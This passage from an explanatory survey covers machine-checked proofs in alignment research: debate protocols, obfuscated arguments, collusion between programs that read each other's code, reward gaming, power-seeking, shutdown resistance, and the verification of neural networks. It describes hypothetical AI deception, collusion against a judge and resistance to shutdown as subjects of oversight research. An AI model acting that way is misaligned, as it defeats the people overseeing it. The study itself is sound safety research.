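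The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so the proof relies partly on the program it is supposed to back up. The proof also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A fault in one compiler is unlikely to occur in the other.

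The official kernel, written in C++, still has no such proof. Lean4lean follows it closely, and de Moura expected its verification to be finished within a few months. In the meantime, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. But these extra checks cannot yet handle the largest projects, such as the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, which are also the hardest for people to inspect themselves.

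Even a perfect kernel is only as reliable as the rules it enforces. Mathematicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly if it is provable in that stronger set theory. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in a form of set theory that mathematicians have studied for decades.

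### A checklist

Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, acknowledges that a formal statement may not express the intended theorem and that a proof checker's kernel may have faults. He still argues that a formal proof is much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar informal one, and he wants authors to supply a formal proof whenever they publish a result obtained with AI. The steps below follow the order of Buzzard's questions, with a last step for anyone who wants to use the written proof.

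| Step | What to do | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses from outside Mathlib, with the paper | Statements that are weaker than the paper's theorem or about something else |
| 2 | Test the definitions on small cases, including 0, and try to disprove the statement | False statements and impossible assumptions |
| 3 | Compile the code in isolation, using the authors' versions of Lean and Mathlib | Incomplete or outdated code |
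| 4 | Run `#print axioms` on the main theorem | Missing proofs, extra assumptions and reliance on compiled programs |
| 5 | Run Comparator with an independently written statement | Redefined symbols and other tricks that change the theorem's meaning |
| 6 | Recheck the proof with current versions of several kernels | A fault in any one kernel |
| 7 | Have an expert referee the written proof and compare its lemmas with the Lean code | Errors that the Lean proof avoided by taking a different route |

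## Which theorems of alignment research can be machine-checked?

One alignment theorem with a finished Lean proof concerns debate, a contest between two AI systems before a judge who is less capable than either. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. One system defends an answer and the other looks for mistakes. Training rewards whichever one convinces the judge, which can work only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

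The 2018 proposal included a theorem that such debates can in principle settle a huge class of problems, but the honest system might need an astronomical amount of computing to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this obstacle for a narrower class. In its version of debate, an honest debater does little more work than the task itself takes, and the judge does far less.

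### Checking one step of many

Suppose a task takes T steps, and some of them call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, one human judgement would be enough to check the final answer, however large T is. The first debater, Alice, writes out all T steps. The second, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong, and a verifier checks only that step, asking a person if necessary. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself. If every step is right, no objection can succeed.

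Real people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as a stochastic oracle. This is a black box that answers each question yes with a fixed probability, independently each time. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, where one step asks whether a particular study has a clear flaw. The debate goes through the steps in order:

1. Alice states the probability of a yes at this step, for instance 3/4.
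2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so the result is random even if only one of them picked honestly.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, the record shows a yes for this step. Otherwise it shows a no.
4. Bob can object to Alice's probability. The verifier then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins the debate if the share of yes answers is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise Bob wins.
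5. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long task. The theorem therefore depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the task is. If each of the judge's probabilities changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by at most K points. A task that asks one question and reports the answer has K = 1. If the final answer is yes only when all 10,000 judgements are yes, K can be as large as 10,000.

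Ignoring constant factors, the honest debaters need K²T log T steps. The verifier needs K² human judgements and K² + ℓ log T steps, where ℓ is the length of a question. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If it is no and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5, whatever she does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result is more reliable.

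The proof compares the real judge with an imaginary one who uses exactly the probabilities Alice states. If all her claims are close to the truth, the two judges are nearly the same, and K limits how far the outcome can move. If a claim is far off, Bob objects, and the verifier's sample very probably confirms his objection. When the correct answer is no, the task itself may produce a mistaken yes with probability up to 1/3. Tolerated inaccuracies add 1/150, and unlucky samples add 1/25 and 1/50, for a total of 2/5.

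The constant factors are large. After an objection, the verifier collects 192 × d² × ln 100 judgements, where d = 150 × K. For K = 1, this is about 20 million. The number doesn't grow with T, but with these constants debate saves human effort only on tasks that would otherwise need more than 20 million judgements.

### What the Lean proof covers

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a Lean 4 proof of the theorem the same month the paper came out. He called the theorem fairly simple and the work a fun exercise that was useful for learning Lean 4. He also wanted the basic definitions ready in case he and his colleagues formalized later results.

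The project's documentation, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists seven files but gives no line count. The Lean proof covers correctness, meaning that the honest side wins often enough. It also counts each participant's questions to the oracle, but not their other computing steps or their memory. It assumes that random numbers come from a trusted source, so it doesn't cover the method in step 2. Some constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean ones when in doubt.

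Irving's main design lesson was to use probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, for which averages always exist. Mathlib's general distributions can have infinitely many outcomes, and a user who wants an average often has to prove first that it exists, so Irving defined his own. He also gave each participant a separately labelled oracle, which lets Lean track who asked which question. The main protocol then took only about 25 lines of code.

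According to Reservoir's *debate* page, the project depends on Mathlib v4.8.0, so it would need updating to work with newer libraries.

### A question asked twice

The written proof fails to account for tasks that repeat a question. Suppose a task repeats one question 10 million times, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The final answer is yes if the first half of the answers contains at least 3,163 more yeses than the second half. A difference that large is two standard deviations and happens by chance about 2% of the time, so the correct final answer is no. The task is also insensitive to the judge's probability, because any change affects both halves equally. K = 1 is therefore large enough, and d is 150.

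A dishonest Alice can state a probability of 1/2 + 1/1200 throughout the first half and 1/2 − 1/1200 throughout the second. An honest Bob objects only to errors of about 1/300 or more. If he objected to a smaller error like hers, the verifier would probably side with Alice, because it tolerates differences of up to 1/600. On average, the first half of the record then has 8,333 more yeses than the second. Alice wins more than 99.9% of the time, although the theorem limits her chance of winning to 2/5.

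The proof fails at the imaginary judge. No single judge can answer the same question with two different probabilities, so K doesn't limit what Alice can do. At each step, the proof changes the imaginary judge's answer to one question and assumes that later steps are unaffected. Anyone who formalized the written argument line by line could not have proved this assumption.

The Lean version seems to avoid the problem. In Irving's code, Alice, Bob and the verifier receive the whole record of earlier answers at every step. The record is one entry longer each time, so no question is repeated, and one imaginary judge can match all of Alice's claims. But this judge's answers may change as the record grows, which makes the example much more sensitive. Its K is proportional to √T, so the K² human judgements grow in proportion to T, and the debate doesn't save any human judgements.

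The debate paper, like OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, comes with a Lean proof that uses a different argument from the written one. Here the difference matters because anyone who applies the written theorem to a task with repeated questions relies on a false step.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The number K appears in the Lean theorem as an explicit assumption. Other premises are about whether the theorem matches real AI systems, which Lean can't check.

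People's answers may not behave like the oracle's. If most people share a misconception, an honest debate will reproduce it. Answers from people who talk to one another are also not independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a judge who is wrong about some questions.

The honest debaters must also be able to predict how people would answer any question in the task. During training, the AI systems would rely on what they have learned about human judgement, which may be inaccurate. The theorem also shows only that a winning honest strategy exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the debaters against each other, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find this strategy.

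The task must consist of steps that people could check one at a time, given enough patience. After training, people no longer take part. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so they depend on Bob continuing to object when he should.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step may be impractical. In a recursive debate, Alice instead divides her claim into smaller claims, Bob chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness that had appeared in experiments. Alice can divide an easy question into claims so difficult that nobody can find the false one.

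Suppose Alice says that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of her claims is false. But to say which one, Bob would have to find a factor, and much of modern encryption relies on this being practically impossible.

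A proof checker would not have exposed this weakness in the 2018 theorem. The theorem assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find the factor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) instead has Bob state a probability for each of Alice's claims. Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error, so hiding the flaw gains her very little.

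The theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can secure a good reward against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. Second, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward close to a limit that depends on how often her answers are correct. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(2q), where q is the number of claims per round. With ten claims, 2^(2q) is about a million, so each round must have only a few.

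Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the claims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, the main theorem might require that lowering each claim's probability by up to one percentage point changes the conclusion's probability by less than half a point. An argument that needs two claims to be true fails this test, because if each claim drops from 100% to 99%, the conclusion drops to about 98%. An argument that needs any two of three independent claims passes, since the conclusion drops only to 99.97%.

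A mathematical proof in which every step is necessary is therefore unstable, and so are many careful arguments in ordinary language. Alice can make such an argument stable by adding independent evidence for each step, but the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. For example, three reports might all repeat the same mistaken source.

If all the conditions hold and training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the size of the changes that the argument must withstand. For ε = 1%, the probability is above 96%. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this one connects honesty to an outcome that training might reach, but researchers still have to test whether training reaches it.

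In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate are enough. For a billion gates, this is 33 bits, or about four letters of text.

### One AI system instead of two

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. They study interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a single AI system that it doesn't trust.

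This can't work for every task that depends on human judgement. Suppose a task collects a million judgements and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false judgement reverses the result, so the verifier would have to check almost all of them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method covers all computations with an oracle, so they prove their own theorems under two special conditions.

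The first condition is that the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the judgements changes. In the most efficient version, the AI system sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its questions and answers, which prevents it from altering them later. It then proves, using a known cryptographic method, that these answers lead to the result it reported. Finally, the verifier asks to see a random sample of the answers and checks them with people. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 500 random checks will miss all of them less than 1% of the time, whether the task involves a thousand judgements or a billion.

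The other condition is that the answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 points. If the AI system commits to the wrong polynomial, checking one point chosen at random from a billion will almost certainly reveal the error. Human judgement has no obvious polynomial form, but people can encode a database as a polynomial.

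The cryptographic methods are secure only against an AI system with limited computing power. For robust tasks, Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against one with unlimited computing power, but these need more messages and more work from the verifier.

Chen and colleagues argue that a robust task is natural when people make the judgements, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer means little. Repeating questions and taking the majority answer protects only against mistaken answers, but a long contract can fail because of one bad clause. Simple debate with a perfectly consistent judge can handle a task that depends on every step. All three later methods need a lot of resources or stop working when a conclusion depends on many fragile steps.

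Irving's Lean proof does not cover the two newer methods, prover-estimator debate and single-prover proofs. Someone formalizing prover-estimator debate would need results on optimization and equilibria in games, while single-prover proofs would first require formal definitions of circuits, error-correcting codes and cryptographic commitments.

### Programs that read each other's code

Oversight by debate also fails if the two AI systems cooperate against the judge. Researchers study an extreme form of this problem with programs that can read each other's source code before they act. The programs usually play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting is always better for a program whose choice can't influence its opponent's.

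*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that base their choice on what they can prove about their opponent. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. By the theorem, if a logical system can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both copies cooperate. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the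 theorem to proof searches of limited length, for large enough k.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean formalization of nine such programs. An AI system reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about what happens when two of them meet. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras used Lean to study agents that can't read each other's code but make binding commitments.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, went much further. AI agents wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. To trust the results, readers need to examine only ten definitions and the logic library the project builds on. The project determines the outcome for 69 of 78 pairs of programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be.

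One of the results solves a problem that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022, and its proof is short. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

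Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations in which programs knew only part of their opponent's identity. At one level of caution, no population reached full cooperation when programs had 47% of the information, but every population did at 48%. If AI systems behaved similarly, limiting what they know about each other could prevent collusion. However, the simulations used eight tiny programs, and real AI systems are far more complex.

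### A false example from 2022

The same project refuted an example in the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell. They claimed that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you defect". The claim seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

But an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so if DIMCID defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is true. Suppose there were a short proof that DIMCID defects. DIMCID could turn it into a proof of the "if" statement, and would then defect. So if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, DIMCID does defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. For large enough k, DIMCID therefore defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

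A proof checker would have caught this mistake, but in 2022 the formalization would have taken a huge amount of work for one example. About 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines prove a single fact about how efficiently the logical system can verify its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version of this fact than Critch and his co-authors had assumed, but it is still strong enough for the theorems.

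### Other alignment theorems

The table gives four more results that alignment researchers have discussed. Three are logical induction (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), the power-seeking theorem (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021), and the result on proxy rewards (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022). The last row applies a classic theorem about computer programs to corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

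| Topic | Statement | Mathematics needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | A program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk | Logic, computability and a fixed-point theorem |
| Proxy rewards | If a system can vary its behaviour freely, a proxy is safe from gaming only if it ranks all behaviours as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant | Vectors and decision processes |
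| Power-seeking | In environments with certain symmetries, most rewards make it optimal to keep more options open | Decision processes and symmetries |
| Corrigibility | No program can decide, for every possible AI program, whether it would ever resist being shut down | Computability |

The core of the result on proxy rewards takes only a few lines. A system's behaviour can be described by how often it reaches each situation, so that its total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Let R be the list of weights for the true reward and S the list for the proxy, both scaled to length 1. If R and S differ, their product R · S is less than 1. Suppose the system changes its behaviour slightly in the direction S − R. The proxy reward then rises in proportion to S · (S − R) = 1 − R · S, and the true reward falls by the same amount, because R · (S − R) = R · S − 1. Mathlib already has the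 vector algebra for this step, but a full formalization would also need to show which changes in behaviour are possible.

The corrigibility result follows from the halting problem, which is also in Mathlib. Suppose an AI program runs another program and resists shutdown if and only if that program finishes. Anyone who could always predict whether such an AI would resist could also predict whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that one carefully designed program accepts shutdown.

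The power-seeking theorem would be harder to apply than to check. It concerns systems that choose the best possible action for their reward, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Its claim about "most rewards" depends on a way of counting all possible rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random. A Lean proof could confirm the theorem without showing that it applies to any particular AI system.

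Some alignment researchers have complained that Mathlib contains almost no game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. That still seems to be true, because people are building game theory outside Mathlib. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a separate Lean library for economics and computation. Reservoir also lists a project on Aumann's agreement theorem, which says roughly that two people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree. Duclaux and colleagues defined their own games too, and took their logic from Foundation, which Reservoir lists as a library built on Mathlib. As with the group theory papers, the projects' definitions may not match.

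AI systems can also produce new theorems and then formalize them. For *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an AI agent spent about 9.5 hours deriving results about attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. The agent formalized the results in Lean only afterwards, and people then made the code easier to read and reuse.

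A checked theorem can still come with exaggerated claims. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility. The paper presents the Lean proof as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. But the theorem applies equally to harmful preferences that meet these conditions, so it can't show that an AI system shares human values.

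*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a study of AI coding systems that improve themselves, handles this better. Where a result depends on statistical facts, the Lean version includes them as explicit hypotheses, and an index shows which results rely on them. Readers can then see what they would have to measure in a real system before applying the theorem.

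## What can be proved about a trained AI system?

The theorems about debate and about programs that read each other's code describe idealised systems. A proof about an existing AI system must show that a neural network with that system's exact weights (the numbers set during training) meets a specification, a precise description of what the system is supposed to do. Further training changes the weights, so the new version needs a new proof.

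### A network with two neurons

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. This is true, because y is the absolute value of x. The method of proof that needs the least computation bounds each part separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because it ignores that x and −x can't both be positive. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is zero or positive, y = x, and if x is negative, y = −x, so y is at most 1 in both cases.

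Adding layers makes both methods worse. Suppose each new layer takes 2y − 1 as its input, where y is the previous layer's output. The true output never exceeds 1, however many layers there are. But the quick method only shows that the first y is between 0 and 2, so it allows 2y − 1 to be anything from −1 to 3, and the second output to be as large as 3 + 1 = 4. The bound doubles with every layer and reaches 1,024 after ten. The graph of the output becomes a zigzag whose number of straight pieces also doubles with every layer, so checking each piece means checking 1,024 cases after ten layers and more than a billion after thirty.

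A person who understands this network can do much better. If the input to a layer is between −1 and 1, its output is between 0 and 1, so the input to the next layer is also between −1 and 1. Proving this takes two cases, and the same short argument covers every layer.

The best general tools use straight lines to bound each neuron's output. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, so the sum of the two outputs is at most 1. In most networks, bounds found this way are not exact. The tools then split the problem by whether a particular neuron's input is positive or negative, draw closer lines for each case, and repeat until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

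### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were eleven teams and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines lines with case splits, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives some of its results.

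| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone moves towards a stable state | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the label | 123 | 0 | 200 |
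| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The tools have become much faster at checking the aircraft networks. Some of the problems originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

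The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their problems unsolved. Transformers, which also underlie today's language models, combine numbers in more complicated ways than ReLU does. The comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because the designers removed transformer problems that a simple method could solve. But they had also made the transformers shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, and the two transformers label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

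Researchers are still looking for a suitable way to verify leading language models, which have billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), for example, draws on correspondences between transformers and the much simpler machines of formal language theory.

The sentence classifiers show how much depends on the specification. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point in a 30-dimensional space. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The specification requires the classifier to be right everywhere in the box. But many points in the box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. Other rewordings may fall outside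 the box, so the proof may not cover a question that a real user asks.

The verifiers can also be wrong. They are large programs, and the competition does not yet require them to produce a proof that a small kernel could check. Agate, which its developer calls an early version, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code.

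Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample. The tool ACT, which came tenth, reported proving all 200 vision transformer problems. The designers had already removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of exposing a mistake there.

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so the network may behave differently from its mathematical description when its scores for two labels are almost tied. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

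### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Most of these properties concern small changes to one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead looked for guarantees about a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs right.

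Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Gross and colleagues studied networks trained to find the largest number in a list. They found that these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, such as 50 compared with 49. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so the largest has the most influence. The researchers used this explanation to design 102 kinds of proof. In each, a written argument shows that the result of a certain calculation is never higher than the network's true accuracy, and a computer then runs the calculation on the network's learned parameters.

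| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because the network averages the contributions of the numbers it reads. In the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the largest number is 40, and the last number, 25, has a special role in the calculation. If the network is right on every input made of 40, 25 and copies of 12, and on every input made of 40, 25 and copies of 7, it is also right when 12 and 7 appear together.

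The shortest proof in the table saves more work by grouping many similar inputs and counting a whole group as wrong unless it can rule out a mistake on every input in the group. It also has to correct for the fault in the two-neuron example, where bounding two parts separately let x take two different values at once. Without that correction, a proof of the same length guarantees only 35%.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required a more detailed explanation of the network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. A proof can therefore test an explanation, because a plausible explanation that misses part of the mechanism will give a poor guarantee.

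The main obstacle was small, unexplained errors. One table of numbers inside the network, the product of several matrices, follows a simple pattern almost perfectly, with a main component about 620 times the size of the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

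Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine two members of a mathematical group. Researchers had proposed different explanations of how these networks work, and the paper gives a new one. For one network, a proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on an older explanation guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%. The new explanation gave useful guarantees for most of the networks.

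People still had to write a new proof for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activity in many layers of a network as a combination of simpler features. The proof keeps track of how far the rewritten activity can be from the real activity:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer.

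K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. If K is 2, an early error can double at every layer, as the bound did in the zigzag example. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within single layers of one type but not for the whole model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 work, now looks for estimates instead of proofs. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for testing estimation methods. One network has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. Its behaviour divides into six regions, and in two of them it weighs the numbers almost equally, to within one part in 2¹¹. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate.

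The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. So far, it has failed to understand one with 432. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as well as one can by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

ARC hopes to eventually estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is low enough. Unlike a valid proof, even a good estimate could be wrong about a particular model. The plan also requires a precise function that scores outputs or outcomes, so researchers using estimates instead of proofs must still define what counts as a catastrophe.

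### Putting the world into the proof

A proof about a network's outputs does not cover how those outputs affect people or machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including these effects in the proof. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions, and a safety specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

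The drone controller in the competition is a small example. Its world model is another neural network, which imitates how a simplified drone moves. The specification uses a function that gives each state of the drone a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, and this number has to keep falling as the drone flies. Each of the 80 problems covers the states whose numbers are within a certain range, and the verifier is α,β-CROWN. Its 68 proofs apply only to the simulated drone, so they don't guarantee how a real one will behave in a gust of wind that the world model doesn't allow for.

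The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme was supposed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that verify the AI's actions.

The plan changed as AI improved. In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped a competition for a team to develop the necessary AI. He expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway, and thought he would more likely than not have selected nobody. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the £18 million for this work went to mathematical tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.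 The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

By that date it had funded a lot of research but had not presented an AI system with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues defined. A common language for modelling different kinds of systems and a database in which many AI agents could build proofs together were still goals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

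### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can define harm precisely enough, or model the world well enough, for a proof to mean much. For example, a medical chatbot's answer may save one reader and injure another, depending on what they already know and what they do next. A world model would have to predict these effects for every reader, and a specification would have to define which ones count as harm. If either leaves something out, the system can cause a disaster without violating its guarantee.

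Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system is used. Where the designers are unsure, the model should allow for more than could really happen. For instance, a model of a power grid could let demand take any value in a very wide range, so that a proof would hold without an accurate forecast.

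Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI system did nothing. Suppose the chance of a blackout tomorrow is 1 in 1,000 if the system does nothing. A specification might allow the system's plan to raise this to at most 1.1 in 1,000. Designers would only have to decide how much risk the system may add, not how safe the grid should be overall.

These replies work well for power grids and aircraft, because engineers already have models of them and people broadly agree that blackouts and collisions are bad. They help much less with the chatbot. If a cautious model includes every possible reader reaction to an answer, almost every answer could lead to harm, and only a system that never answers would pass. The bound would be valid but useless, like the bound of 1,024 on an output that never exceeds 1.

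Even with a perfect model, people would still have to decide whose idea of harm to use. Ammann treats this as an open problem for the social sciences as well as for mathematics. She wants methods that let the people affected discuss which risks are acceptable and that combine their preferences fairly. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

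### Proving things about the software around a model

An AI agent acts through ordinary programs that open files, send messages and make payments. Developers can prove that such a program enforces a limit without knowing anything about the network that uses it. Here is a very small example in Lean:

```
def payout (limit request : Nat) : Nat := min limit request

theorem payout_le (limit request : Nat) :
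    payout limit request ≤ limit :=
  Nat.min_le_left limit request
```

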